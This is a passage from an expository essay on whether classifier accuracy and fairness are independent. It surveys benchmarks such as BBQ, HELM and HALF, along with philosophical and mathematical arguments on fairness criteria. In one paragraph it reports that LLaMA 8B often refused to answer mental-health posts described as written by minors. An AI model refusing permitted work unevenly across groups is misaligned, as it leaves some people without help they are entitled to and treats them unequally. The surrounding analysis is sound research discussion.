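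The limit also weakens when each person has many counterparts. If each person has m versions, a biased set must contain at least one error but may contain only one, so the limit becomes b ≤ m × e. Adult has 710 versions of each person, so an error rate of 1% would be compatible with bias in every prediction. The derivation also depends on giving counterparts the same label. If a woman repaid her loan but a man with the same finances would have defaulted, refusing him is correct, but the evaluator counts it as an error.

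Li and colleagues' rates come from original records and attributes with many values, so neither the limit nor the 50% rule strictly applies to them. Close calls are probably a further explanation. If a classifier gives an applicant a 51% chance of repayment, a small change to the record may change its prediction, and if its probabilities are reliable, it is wrong about such applicants 49% of the time. Predictions for applicants with a 99% chance are much harder to change and are rarely wrong.

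### Fourteen datasets

A larger study supports the idea of close calls. Antonucci, Rossetto and Duvnjak (2025), in *On the Correlation Between Individual Fairness and Predictive Accuracy in Probabilistic Models*, used fourteen datasets that are common in fairness research, ranging from 395 mathematics students to 200,000 census records. They trained Bayesian networks, which link each variable to the ones it directly depends on and store a table of probabilities for each variable. For every test record, they replaced the sensitive attributes, which they call private features, with every other possible combination, and noted the largest change in the predicted probability:

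ρ = max over x of |P(Y = 0 | x, z) − P(Y = 0 | x̂, z)|

Here x̂ stands for the person's real private features, x for the alternatives and z for all the other features. If a model gives a woman an 80% chance of repayment and would give a man with the same record 55%, ρ is 0.25. The lender would approve both, so her prediction counts as fair in the fairness confusion matrix, but ρ still reflects the effect of her sex on the predicted probability. Antonucci and colleagues call ρ the "fairness robustness level", although a higher value means a less robust prediction.

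When the records in Adult were sorted by ρ, accuracy clearly declined from the least sensitive tenth to the most sensitive. The model was right about 84% of the time overall. The predicted probabilities also got worse. This isn't because confident predictions have less room to change, since a predicted probability of 95% could fall by up to 95 points, while one of 50% can change by only 50.

Antonucci and colleagues trained ten networks on each dataset, leaving out a different tenth of the records each time. The private features affected the predictions of all ten networks in only two datasets, Adult and another set of census records. In four more (bank marketing, law school results and two versions of COMPAS), they affected the predictions of some networks, and accuracy again fell as sensitivity rose. In the other eight, they had no effect in any network, because the learning algorithm kept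 no direct connection between the private features and the outcome once it had the other features. The predictions for these eight datasets are all fair by the counterpart test, with no loss of accuracy, though they may still depend on proxies.

To test the eight datasets anyway, the researchers forced the networks to connect the outcome to every feature. The decline appeared there too, though it was usually less marked where the networks predicted poorly. This evidence is weaker than the results from the other six datasets, because a network that keeps features the algorithm had rejected must estimate more probabilities from the same records. The extra noise could make a prediction both more sensitive and less accurate.

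Antonucci and colleagues show the decline in charts but give no correlation coefficient, so its strength is hard to judge. They also stress that the analysis is purely correlational, so making a model less sensitive would not necessarily make it more accurate. Sex or age might be helping the model with its hardest cases, and removing those features would then cause even more errors. They suggest using an ordinary model for people whose predictions barely depend on private features and a fairness-constrained one for the rest. Any loss of accuracy would then affect only the second group, but the researchers leave testing this to future work.

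### Comparing models instead of predictions

The evidence so far compares predictions by the same classifier. Someone choosing between classifiers needs to know whether the more accurate ones are also fairer, and the pattern within a classifier may not hold between them. In Li and colleagues' results, wrong predictions were biased more often than correct ones, both for the uncorrected network and for the one corrected with SenSeI. Yet the corrected network was fairer and less accurate than the uncorrected one.

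Most comparisons across many models use language models as classifiers, with the model picking an answer from a fixed list. Wang and colleagues' pronoun test nearly meets the conditions of the derivation above, because the "her" and "his" versions of each sentence have the same right answer and the researchers score both. However, their fairness score, UCerF, also counts differences in confidence.

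The SynthBias paper tested the same eight models on WinoBias, an older set of sentences, on its own harder set, SynthBias, and on WinoBias again as a multiple-choice test. The correlations below are calculated from the paper's published scores.

| Test | Accuracy | Fairness (UCerF) | Correlation across the eight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinoBias | 75–93% | 0.78–0.84 | +0.32 |
| SynthBias | 65–85% | 0.68–0.82 | −0.17 |
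| WinoBias, multiple choice | 34–95% | 0.86–1.00 | −0.94 |

Taken alone, the first of these results suggests that accuracy and fairness go together, the second that they are almost unrelated, and the third that one comes at the expense of the other. The first two correlations change too much with the choice of models to mean much. On WinoBias, Mixtral-8x7B was the best of the eight models on both scores, and adding four others that Wang and colleagues tested raises the correlation to about 0.7. On SynthBias, leaving out the small model Pythia-1B changes the correlation from −0.17 to +0.33.

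The strong negative correlation on the multiple-choice test is caused by three models that scored at chance, answering about 34% of the three-option questions correctly. If a model's answers don't depend on the sentence, they don't depend on the pronoun in it either, so these three had fairness scores between 0.98 and 1.00. Among the three models that were right more than 80% of the time, Mixtral-8x7B ranked first on both accuracy and fairness, Falcon-40B second and Mistral-7B third. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but the overall pattern fits the derivation. Bias can be low because a model is hardly doing the task or because it makes few mistakes, and it has the most room to be high between these extremes.

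Wang and colleagues also asked the models to reason step by step before answering. Mistral-7B improved in both accuracy (87.5% to 95.1%) and fairness (0.78 to 0.92). Pythia-12B became fairer (0.78 to 0.89) but much less accurate (83.4% to 58.8%), and AmberSafe got worse on both. The Mistral-7B result is evidence for practical independence in one model, which a correlation across models could not have shown, because its fairness improved without any loss of accuracy.

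### Does performance predict fairness?

*HALF* (Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues, 2025) concludes that high accuracy does not guarantee fairness. It tested eight language models from 2024 and 2025 on twelve datasets, in areas such as medicine, law and recruitment. Its main example is DeepSeek-V3, which answered 77.5% of a set of medical questions correctly but lost an average of 14.4 points when the questions contained misleading cues. The most accurate model, o4-mini, was right 92.5% of the time and lost only 1.9 points. However, these cues target errors of reasoning, such as giving too much weight to recent cases, and do not involve the patient's sex or ethnicity, so the example is about robustness more than fairness.

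Two of their other tests do involve people's characteristics. In one, the researchers added a gender and an ethnicity to medical exam questions and measured how much accuracy changed from a neutral version. In the other, models had to identify which articles of the European Convention on Human Rights a state had violated. The researchers compared macro-F1, the F1 score averaged over the possible legal outcomes, between cases against Eastern European states and cases against other European states.

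| Model | Medical questions: accuracy (%) | Average change with gender and ethnicity (points) | Legal cases: macro-F1 (%) | Gap between regions (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 83.6 | 0.9 | 52.6 | 10.6 |
| Claude 4 | 77.2 | 0.8 | 58.6 | 9.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.1 | 1.5 | 60.2 | 6.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 64.8 | 1.1 | 46.0 | 6.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 64.5 | 1.5 | 53.8 | 5.6 |
| LLaMA 8B | 32.4 | 1.9 | 24.8 | 2.5 |
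| LLaMA 3B | 30.7 | 2.0 | 14.2 | 1.8 |
| LLaMA 1B | 19.3 | 1.7 | 12.3 | 2.5 |

Performance predicts fairness in both tests, but in opposite directions. On the medical questions, the correlation between accuracy and the size of the change is about −0.85, so the more accurate models showed smaller changes. On the legal cases, the correlation between macro-F1 and the gap is about +0.85, so models with higher macro-F1 treated the two regions less equally.

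Neither figure is strong evidence. There are only about 300 medical questions, so a change of one point is about three answers. A net change also hides answers that changed in opposite directions and cancelled out. On the legal cases, a model with a macro-F1 of 12 has little room for a gap between regions. LLaMA 1B and o4-mini both had gaps of about 20% relative to their performance. Without the three LLaMA models, the legal correlation falls to about 0.15.

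The tests also measure different kinds of fairness. *Fairness Definitions in Language Models Explained* (Doan, Chu and colleagues, 2024) lists four approaches for large models: how often groups appear in the output, which stereotypes it contains, whether it changes when the group changes, and whether performance differs between groups. The medical test uses the third approach and the legal test uses the fourth. On the legal test, even a model that ignored nationality might do worse on Eastern European cases because they were harder.

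A mental health dataset gives a clearer example of two models with similar performance but very different fairness. On neutral posts, LLaMA 8B had a macro-F1 of 59.8% and GPT-4.1-mini had 62.7%. When the researchers added a description of the writer as a minor, GPT-4.1-mini's score fell by 1 point and LLaMA 8B's fell by almost 35. Much of LLaMA 8B's drop came from refusals to answer. Mekky and colleagues attribute these to inconsistent safety filtering, but also point out that refusing some groups more than others is a form of discrimination.

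Their recruitment test is the closest to the lender example. Each model accepted or rejected 500 applicants, then decided again after the researchers changed the gender and ethnicity stated on the résumé. Claude 4 changed 9% of its decisions and LLaMA 1B changed 37%. These decisions have no accuracy score because nobody knows which applicants deserved to be accepted, so the test can't help to establish how far accuracy and fairness are independent.

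### Benchmarks that combine correctness and bias

Some tests connect the two scores by design. *BBQ* (Parrish, Chen and colleagues, 2021) is a widely used set of 58,492 questions about social stereotypes. One question describes a 78-year-old and a 22-year-old at a book club and asks who was forgetful. In the ambiguous version, the text doesn't show who was forgetful, so the right answer is "unknown". The other version adds that the 22-year-old couldn't remember some members' names, which makes the 22-year-old the right answer.

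BBQ has an accuracy score and a bias score for each version. *PakBBQ* (2025), a culturally adapted edition, gives the formulas. For the questions with enough information, the bias score is

s = 2 × (stereotyped answers / answers other than "unknown") − 1

It is 1 if all of these answers fit the stereotype, 0 if half do and −1 if none do. For ambiguous questions, the benchmark multiplies the score by the error rate:

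s(ambiguous) = (1 − accuracy) × s

A model that wrongly picks a person in 10% of ambiguous questions, and follows the stereotype in 80% of those cases, gets a bias score of 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. A second model that has the same preference for stereotypes but picks a person in half of the questions gets 0.30. Multiplying by the error rate makes sense as a measure of harm, because the second model gives five times as many stereotyped answers. But it also gives a more accurate model a lower bias score even if its preference for stereotypes is just as strong.

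For ambiguous questions, the bias score cannot exceed the error rate. The score is also limited for the other questions. BBQ repeats each item with the two groups swapped, so the right answer fits the stereotype half the time. If a model never answers "unknown" to these questions, its bias score equals its accuracy when the right answer fits the stereotype minus its accuracy when it doesn't. A model that is 95% accurate overall would have the highest possible bias score, 0.10, if it were 100% accurate in the first case and 90% in the second. This is twice the error rate, the same limit as for pairs of counterparts. Parrish and colleagues found much smaller differences in accuracy in the models they tested, up to 3.4 percentage points overall and more than 5 on gender for most models.

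Low bias doesn't guarantee accuracy. A model that picked one of three options at random would have bias scores close to zero but be right only a third of the time. *Beyond Bias Scores* (2025), a study of small language models, calls this kind of result "vacuous neutrality" in its subtitle.

Mekky and colleagues also used the ambiguous BBQ questions. The average bias score was 3.3 percentage points from zero for Claude 4, 9.5 for GPT-4.1 and 22.6 for LLaMA 1B. These scores include the error rate, so the ranking could reflect differences in accuracy, stereotyping or both.

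HELM, a language model benchmark that Stanford researchers published in 2022, ties fairness to accuracy even more closely. It rewrites test questions, for example by changing gendered words or switching to African American English. Its fairness score is the model's worst result across the original and rewritten versions, so it cannot be higher than accuracy. The score resembles the true fair share in the fairness confusion matrix, which also requires a right answer for every version.

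Developers still use BBQ, and Anthropic lists it among the bias evaluations in a system card from early 2026. However, as models approach perfect accuracy on the questions, both bias scores must approach zero, and the benchmark becomes less useful for telling a model that has no preference for stereotypes from one that rarely makes a mistake. An evaluator could look at the ambiguous score before the multiplication, but that score depends entirely on wrong answers, and a very accurate model gives few of them.

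## The view that fairness is partly made of accuracy

Benchmarks such as HELM link fairness to accuracy in how they calculate scores, but some legal scholars and philosophers think accuracy is part of the concept of fairness itself. Equal opportunity, equalized odds and predictive parity all compare how often a classifier is right or wrong about different groups, so they already measure a kind of accuracy. If fairness always required accuracy, an inaccurate classifier could never be fair, and the two would not be logically independent.

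### The argument from definitions

Cofone (2025), in *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI*, a conference draft, argues that where a definition of fairness includes accuracy, the two can't be at odds. Cofone concludes that making a classifier fairer by equal opportunity, equalized odds or predictive parity doesn't make it less accurate. (Most of the draft is about a different argument, that the recorded label is a poor stand-in for what the decision-maker cares about.)

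The conclusion doesn't follow. These criteria use the same rates as accuracy, but they require the rates to be equal, while accuracy depends on how good they are. With p for a group's base rate, its accuracy is

accuracy = p × TPR + (1 − p) × (1 − FPR)

A lender who flips a coin for every applicant satisfies equalized odds, as does one who approves everyone. With coin flips, the true positive rate and false positive rate are both 50% for each sex, and half the decisions are correct.

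The table compares the coin with a perfect predictor, using the lender's base rates from the first section (80% for women and 40% for men).

| Criterion | Perfect predictor | Coin flip |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Fails (approves 80% of women, 40% of men) | Passes (50% of each) |
| Equal opportunity | Passes | Passes |
| Equalized odds | Passes | Passes |
| Predictive parity | Passes (everyone approved repays) | Fails (80% of approved women repay, 40% of men) |
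| Equal accuracy | Passes (100% for each) | Passes (50% for each) |
| Individual fairness | Fails if similar applicants turn out differently | Passes |

A perfect classifier passes every test that compares errors, because it makes none. Cofone is right to the extent that these criteria, unlike demographic parity, never count against such a classifier. *Fairness Interventions in Classification* (Souverain and Égré, 2024) uses American census records in which 4% of people under 29 earned more than $50,000, compared with 24% of those between 29 and 37. A classifier that got every income right would miss demographic parity by 20 percentage points. Souverain and Égré prefer equalized odds because it takes the true labels into account.

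However, a classifier can pass these tests without being accurate. The coin fails predictive parity, but a lender who approved one reliable woman and one reliable man, and refused the other 1,998 applicants, would pass it with an accuracy of 40%.

Making error rates more equal can also make a classifier worse. Suppose the lender gets better records for women, so that their TPR is 90% and their FPR 10%, while the men's rates stay at 75% and 25%. It could restore equalized odds by picking 37.5% of the women at random and deciding their cases by coin flip instead of by their records. The women's rates would then match the men's, but their accuracy would fall from 90% to 75% and no man would be better off, which is known as levelling down. Some methods do meet fairness criteria by randomising an existing classifier's predictions, which *Algorithmic Fairness with Monotone Likelihood Ratios* (2025)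 calls "intuitively disturbing". A footnote in Cofone's own draft quotes the legal scholar Sandra Mayson, who warns that equalising error rates might add so many errors that communities of colour end up worse off.

A mathematical result also counts against the general claim. In *The Implicit Fairness Criterion of Unconstrained Learning*, Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt prove that in many settings, training a model without any fairness condition produces group calibration, which means that people with the same score are equally likely to have a positive label whatever their group. They also prove that as a score gets closer to the best achievable one, it violates equalized odds and demographic parity more strongly. A perfect predictor would satisfy equalized odds, but the best score a lender can get from real records is usually far from perfect. So calibration tends to come with accuracy, while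 equalized odds can conflict with it, even though both criteria compare predictions with outcomes.

Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, agrees with Cofone that many of the apparent conflicts are not real, but sees this as a problem. Kasy argues that most definitions of bias measure departures from maximum profit, so a decision-maker who maximises profit counts as fair. Such definitions serve the decision-maker and leave out the welfare of disadvantaged groups. This objection doesn't apply to equalized odds, which cost the lender in Hardt and colleagues' credit example a fifth of its profit. But it does show that a lack of conflict may result from a weakness in the definition of fairness.

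### Trials and lotteries

A coin flip is a good way to decide who kicks off a football match, but it seems a poor way to decide who gets a loan and an outrageous way to decide whether someone is guilty. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls drew a distinction that helps to explain why.

Under perfect procedural justice, people know what a just result would be and have a procedure that is sure to produce it. If they want equal slices of cake, they can make the person who cuts it take the last slice. Under imperfect procedural justice, they know what a just result would be, but no procedure is sure to produce it. A criminal trial should convict all of the guilty and none of the innocent, but it sometimes fails. Under pure procedural justice, the procedure is the only standard for a just result. If gamblers freely make a series of fair bets, the money they end up with is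 justly theirs, whoever wins.

A lottery among people with equal claims is a case of pure procedural justice. It has no right winner, so accuracy does not apply to it. A court that flipped coins would give innocent people of every race the same chance of acquittal and so would satisfy equalized odds, but it would still wrong the innocent people it convicted. Most uses of classifiers resemble a trial, because the label stands for a fact that is supposed to justify the decision. Some decisions combine the two. A university with 300 qualified applicants and 100 places could use an accurate test to find the 300 and a lottery to choose among them. Cofone accepts that lotteries and equal shares are sometimes fair, which is hard to reconcile with making accuracy part of fairness in general.

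An innocent defendant's complaint about being convicted doesn't depend on how the court treats anyone else. Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, calls this kind of fairness non-comparative because it concerns whether people get the treatment they ought to get. Equalized odds measures comparative fairness, which concerns how one person's or group's treatment compares with another's. Accuracy is plausibly part of non-comparative fairness, at least where there is a right answer. Even then, people disagree about how much accuracy anyone is owed, and Hellman doubts that people have a right to the best decision-making tool available.

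### Equal accuracy with unequal errors

Hellman's main argument is about comparative fairness. In an invented example, 100 Greens and 100 Blues take a test for a disease.

| | Greens | Blues |
|---|---|---|
| Sick, positive result | 60 | 16 |
| Healthy, positive result | 20 | 5 |
| Sick, negative result | 6 | 22 |
| Healthy, negative result | 14 | 57 |
| Accuracy | 74% | 73% |
| Positive results that are right | 75% | 76% |
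| Sick people with the right result | 91% | 42% |
| Healthy people with the right result | 41% | 92% |

The test is about equally accurate for the two groups, and a positive result means nearly the same thing for both. But it tends to give false positives to healthy Greens and to miss the disease in sick Blues. If an algorithm that advised on parole had the same figures, most of the peaceful Greens would stay in prison and most of the dangerous Blues would go free.

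According to Hellman, predictive parity matters for what to believe, while fairness usually concerns what to do, which also depends on how harmful mistakes would be. A doctor may recommend rabies shots for a baby after a bat gets into the house, even though the baby almost certainly doesn't have rabies, because a missed case would be fatal. Airport security accepts many false alarms for the same reason, while criminal courts try hard to avoid convicting the innocent. The balance between false positives and false negatives reflects a judgement about the harm each would cause, and a court that required less proof against Black defendants than against white ones would clearly be discriminating.

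Hellman therefore proposes comparing the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate. In the example, it is about 6.5 for Greens and 0.14 for Blues. An unequal ratio is a warning sign and not unfairness in itself, because the ratio also depends on who is in each group. If the police arrested people at random, a court would rightly acquit far more of them than if the police had strong evidence. Hellman thinks an unequal ratio is a reason to check whether the data are biased and whether the algorithm is compounding an earlier injustice. For example, an algorithm might penalize prisoners for leaving school early when the state had given them bad schools.

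Unequal accuracy is an even less reliable sign of unfairness. Hellman imagines an exam that measures women's knowledge better than men's. Whether this is unfair to men depends on the direction of the errors. The exam might be less accurate for men because it gives good grades to some who haven't studied.

On this view accuracy is a means to fairness, and the two still need separate scores. Hellman considers better overall accuracy the most promising way to reduce unequal error ratios, and suggests letting algorithms use race to decide how much weight to give other features. Unstable housing, for instance, might be a better predictor of reoffending for white people than for Black people. Liu and colleagues' proof is a reason for some caution, because it implies that a more accurate score can have more unequal error rates. Collecting new information about the group whose predictions are less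 reliable is a safer way to reduce the inequality than fitting the old records more closely.

### People, coins and rooms

The philosopher Brian Hedden rejects error-rate criteria more completely. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), he lists eleven statistical criteria and looks for a perfectly fair algorithm that violates them. If one exists, the criteria it violates can't be necessary for fairness.

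In Hedden's example, each person randomly receives a weighted coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads, then goes to one of two rooms, also at random. The algorithm uses the number on the label as the person's score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. It doesn't use the room, and no other method could be expected to predict as well.

Room A has 12 people with coins marked 0.75 and 8 with coins marked 0.125. Room B has 10 people with coins marked 0.6 and 10 with coins marked 0.4. If the coins land heads exactly as often as marked, 10 of the 20 people in each room get heads.

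| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (heads) | 50% | 50% |
| Predicted heads | 60% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Predictions of heads that are right | 75% | 60% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 60% |

The algorithm fails demographic parity, equal opportunity, equalized odds, predictive parity and equal accuracy. It also fails Hellman's test, because the ratio of its error rates is 3 in room A and 1 in room B. These failures occur because the coins in room B are closer to 50:50 and so harder to predict. The impossibility theorems don't explain them, since the two rooms have equal base rates. Hedden concludes that none of these criteria is necessary for fairness, though violating one may be evidence that something is wrong. Hellman could accept this, because she described unequal error ratios only as a warning sign.

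Hedden keeps only one criterion on the list, calibration within groups. In each room, 75% of the people with a score of 0.75 should get heads, and likewise for every other score. Hedden points out in a footnote that this combines a fairness condition, that a given score should go with the same proportion of heads in each group, with an accuracy condition, that the proportion should equal the score. A lender with calibrated scores could halve them all, so that 80% of applicants with a score of 0.4 repaid, whether they were women or men. The scores would then be badly wrong but would still meet the fairness condition.

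Calibration isn't enough for fairness. If 80% of women and 40% of men repay their loans, a lender that gave every woman a score of 0.8 and every man 0.4 would be perfectly calibrated. With a threshold of 0.5, it would approve all the women and refuse all the men.

Long (2021) reaches similar conclusions in *Fairness in Machine Learning: Against False Positive Rate Equality as a Measure of Fairness*, arguing that people have no reason to prefer being in the group with the better false positive rate, because the rate describes the group and not how anyone in it is treated. The original lender approves 150 of the 600 men who would default, a false positive rate of 25%. If 600 more men applied, all with no income, and the lender refused them all, the rate would fall to 12.5% without changing any decision about the others. Long also regards calibration as necessary but not sufficient for fairness,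 and treats needless inaccuracy as a separate complaint, since someone who gets a careless prediction can object to it even if everyone else's was equally careless.

### Replies to Hedden

One reply is that predictions about people differ from predictions about coins. Hedden's algorithm reads each person's chances from that person's own coin, but a lender has to estimate them from the records of other people who seem similar. Hertweck (2023), in *People are not coins*, summarises a paper written with Viganò, Heitz and Loi, which argues that these kinds of prediction are morally different and need different fairness criteria. This weakens the inference from the coin case to lending. However, Hedden also gives a version with real behaviour, such as reoffending, in which a calibrated algorithm makes predictions about people before they are randomly assigned to rooms. Even if the algorithm uses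 other people's records, it can violate the same criteria without being unfair to anyone because of their room. Hedden acknowledges that this version can't reproduce the case of a group whose history has shaped its members' records.

The philosophers Seth Lazar and Jake Stone object mainly to that missing history. In *On the Site of Predictive Justice* (2023), they agree that the coin algorithm is not unjust, because the gap in performance has an innocent statistical cause, the rooms have no history of injustice and nothing depends on the predictions. The gap would start to look less fair if people played the game repeatedly, with prizes and penalties, and worse still if one room also held people whom society had long treated badly. Hedden asks what fairness requires everywhere, and Lazar and Stone think what it requires in an unjust society matters at least as much. A criterion that fails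 Hedden's test can still be a good one for lenders to follow.

Other critics doubt the criterion that Hedden keeps. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, argues that people don't regard a lack of calibration as unfair bias in ordinary hiring, and that it is hard to see why algorithms should be different. Everyone also belongs to many groups, so scores that are calibrated for women as a whole may be too low for young women. If the lender had to be calibrated for every group, it would have to predict perfectly, because the people who will repay are also a group. Fairness would then require complete accuracy, and no real classifier would be fair. Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, instead propose a weaker criterion, Spanning, which can hold alongside equalized odds even when calibration can't.

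### Unequal performance as an injustice

Lazar and Stone make the strongest case for treating accuracy as part of fairness. They call a model predictively just only if nobody could improve its performance for disadvantaged groups without a disproportionate loss for advantaged ones. They argue that this standard helps remedy past injustice and avoid sustaining it, since people tend to design measurements and models around the better-off. One of their examples is exam-monitoring software that works less well on darker skin, partly because cameras use light skin as the default.

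Their principle concerns how good predictions are for disadvantaged people, so a lender can satisfy equalized odds by making equal errors and still violate it. A lender who flipped coins for everyone would violate it if usable records existed, because those records could improve predictions for the disadvantaged group without making them worse for the other group. The lender who ignored some women's records to match the men's error rates would also violate it if women were the disadvantaged group.

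Even so, accuracy and justice remain logically independent under this theory. Suppose a classifier is right about 95% of 900 advantaged people and 60% of 100 disadvantaged people. Its accuracy is 91.5%, but it is unjust if its makers could easily have collected better data on the disadvantaged group. If nobody could have done better for either group, a much less accurate classifier might meet the principle. The theory does rule out judging fairness from the gap between groups alone, because an evaluator also needs to know how much of the shortfall was avoidable. That is harder to establish than an error rate because it depends on how models that nobody has built would perform.

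### Fair predictions and fair decisions

In these examples the lender's predictions and decisions are the same, but in practice they can differ. A lender might keep its most accurate scores but set different thresholds for different groups, or offer some applicants smaller loans. The philosopher Fabian Beigang calls the two resulting problems predictive fairness and allocative fairness, and argues that they need different solutions.

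Hedden makes a similar distinction and illustrates it with congestion charges, which reduce traffic but burden poorer drivers more. A city could add exemptions, but Hedden thinks it would do better to keep the charge simple and cut poorer people's income tax. Similarly, an institution can often leave a fair and accurate algorithm alone and change how it uses the predictions. Hedden admits that this isn't always possible, since a company that sells risk scores to the police, for example, can't reform the courts.

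With this division, much of the conflict between accuracy and demographic parity arises in the decision rather than in the classifier. Lazar and Stone also separate the two stages, but they hold that a prediction can be unjust regardless of how anyone uses it. They warn that engineers who adjust predictions to bring about their own idea of a just society may bypass the democratic process. They advise testing a model's performance for each group across a range of reasonable thresholds and leaving the choice of threshold to the people with the authority to make the decision.

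## The view that fairness costs accuracy

A fairness rule limits the choice of classifiers, no matter who sets the thresholds. If a lender must approve women and men at the same rate, and the most accurate classifier it could build breaks that rule, it has to use a less accurate one. On this view, accuracy and fairness are not independent in practice, because beyond some point improving one makes the other worse.

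The argument is short. List every classifier that the lender could build, then cross out those that break the rule. The best classifier left can't be more accurate than the best on the full list, because it was on the full list as well. If the rule crosses out every classifier that tied for most accurate, the best one left is worse. Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, write this as a function of the required level of fairness, τ:

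F(τ) = (lowest error with fairness of at least τ) − (lowest error with no requirement)

F never falls as τ rises, since a stricter rule only crosses out more classifiers.

The same reasoning applies to any restriction, such as a limit on the lender's computing budget, so it isn't specific to fairness. It also doesn't establish how much accuracy is lost, if any, because that depends on the fairness criterion and the data.

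### Equal approval rates and a perfect predictor

Suppose a lender has equal numbers of female and male applicants, 60% of the women and 30% of the men will repay, and the lender can predict exactly who will. Demographic parity requires it to approve the same share of each sex. If it approves 60%, half of the men it approves will default, so it makes the wrong decision for 30% of all the men. If it approves 30%, it has to reject half of the women who would repay, which is 30% of all the women. At 45%, it makes the wrong decision for 15% of each sex. The overall error rate is 15% at any approval rate from 30% to 60% and higher outside that range, so accuracy can't exceed 85%.

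Equal opportunity and equalized odds cost this lender nothing, because a perfect predictor already satisfies both.

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove the general result for demographic parity. With p₁ and p₂ for the base rates and e₁ and e₂ for the error rates of the two groups,

e₁ + e₂ ≥ |p₁ − p₂|

The proof relies on the fact that each wrong prediction adds or removes one approval, so a group's approval rate can't differ from its base rate by more than its error rate. If both groups have the same approval rate, their error rates must add up to at least the gap between their base rates, so at least one group has an error rate of half that gap or more. If the rule tolerates some difference between the approval rates, the minimum sum of the error rates falls by that difference. A tolerance of 10 points would let the lender above reach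 90% accuracy.

The bound gives both groups the same weight regardless of size, but overall accuracy can stay high even when many decisions about a small group are wrong. If men were 10% of the applicants, the lender could keep its decisions about women unchanged and approve 60% of the men. It would be 97% accurate overall but wrong about 30% of the men. *On the relation between accuracy and fairness in binary classification* (Žliobaitė, 2015) shows that a perfect predictor loses accuracy equal to the smaller group's share of the population times the reduction in the approval gap.

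### The early experiments

Researchers had seen this loss of accuracy in experiments long before Zhao and Gordon's proof. In 2009, Calders, Kamiran and Pechenizkiy reported that all the methods they had tried lost some accuracy when they made predictions depend less on the sensitive attribute. In the same year, Kamiran and Calders introduced a method called massaging. It ranks the people in the training data by their estimated chance of a positive label. It then changes the labels of the lowest-ranked men with positive labels and of an equal number of the highest-ranked women with negative ones, until both sexes have the same rate of positive labels. A classifier then learns from the altered labels.

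Žliobaitė tried massaging on Adult, a census dataset on incomes, and measured accuracy against the unaltered labels. For logistic regression without sex as an input, massaging cut the gap in positive predictions between men and women from 17.6 points to 6.9 and lowered accuracy from 84.9% to 83.5%. A decision tree lost 1.5 points of accuracy for a similar reduction in the gap. Naive Bayes started at a lower accuracy, 81.4%, and lost none of it when its gap fell from 10.9 points to 6.8.

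Žliobaitė points out that such comparisons can mislead, because a classifier that approves almost nobody has hardly any gap. Logistic regression with sex as an input had a slightly smaller gap than the data, 18.3 points against 19.9, but only because it made fewer positive predictions. Its gap was 61% of the largest possible at its approval rate, compared with 54% for the data. Žliobaitė therefore recommends comparing classifiers at the same approval rate, or adjusting both the accuracy and fairness scores for it.

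Zhao and Gordon also used the Adult dataset. They trained a neural network alongside an "adversary", a second network trained to predict a person's sex from the first network's internal features. Training penalised the first network when the adversary succeeded, and the researchers varied the weight of this penalty.

| Weight of the penalty | Overall error | Women's and men's error rates added | Gap in positive predictions |
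|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 27.5 points | 18.9 points |
| 0.1 | 15.9% | 27.8 | 19.0 |
| 1 | 16.2% | 28.6 | 11.3 |
| 5 | 16.6% | 29.5 | 3.2 |
| 50 | 20.1% | 36.0 | 2.8 |

The network could remove most of its gap while losing about one point of accuracy, but in the last row of the table accuracy falls another 3.5 points and the gap narrows by only 0.4. Zhao and Gordon present the table as confirming their theory, but it does so only loosely. The base rates in Adult are 31.0% for men and 11.3% for women, so under exact parity the two error rates must add up to at least 19.7 points. The network's error rates already added up to 27.5 points before any penalty, so the bound doesn't explain why they rose.

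### What sets the size of the cost

Menon and Williamson's analysis covers classifiers that are imperfect because the records don't settle who will repay. Write q(x) for the probability that an applicant with features x will repay, and s(x) for the probability that such an applicant belongs to the group with the higher approval rate. If accuracy were the only aim, the lender would approve everyone with q(x) above ½. Menon and Williamson prove that the best way to reduce the approval gap is to approve an applicant if

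q(x) > ½ + λ × (s(x) − k)

where k is a constant and λ sets how much weight fairness gets. An applicant who seems likely to belong to the favoured group needs a higher chance of repayment, and one who seems unlikely to belong to it can have a lower chance. If the classifier knows each applicant's group, s(x) is always 0 or 1, and the rule becomes one threshold for women and another for men.

The loss of accuracy comes entirely from applicants whose decision changes. Reversing the decision on an applicant who has probability q(x) of repaying lowers the expected number of correct decisions by |2q(x) − 1|. The reduction is 0.9 for an applicant with a 95% chance of repaying and 0.1 for one with a 55% chance.

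Suppose a lender has 1,000 female and 1,000 male applicants. Of the women, 500 have a 90% chance of repayment and 500 have a 10% chance. Of the men, 400 have a 90% chance and 600 have a 10% chance. The most accurate rule approves 50% of the women and 40% of the men. To equalize the approval rates, the lender could approve 100 more men, but it would expect to lose 80 correct decisions out of 2,000, or 4 percentage points of accuracy. Now suppose that 100 of those 600 men have a 45% chance instead. By approving them, the lender would expect to lose only 10 correct decisions, or half a percentage point.

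This helps explain Žliobaitė's results. A perfect predictor has no borderline decisions, so reversing any of them turns a right answer into a wrong one. About a third of the people in the Adult dataset are women, so a perfect predictor would lose about a third of a point of accuracy for each point by which the gap between men and women was reduced, while logistic regression lost only about an eighth of a point.

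A fairness requirement lowers accuracy only if the most accurate classifier doesn't already meet it. How fair that classifier is depends on what Menon and Williamson call alignment, the extent to which the features that predict the label also predict the sensitive attribute. If income predicts repayment and women and men have similar incomes, the most accurate classifier will approve both at similar rates, and demographic parity will reduce accuracy very little. At the other extreme, if all the women repay and all the men default, a lender with equal numbers of each can't do better than 50% accuracy under demographic parity. *Classification with Fairness Constraints* (2018) also traces the loss of accuracy to alignment, for a wider class of fairness criteria.

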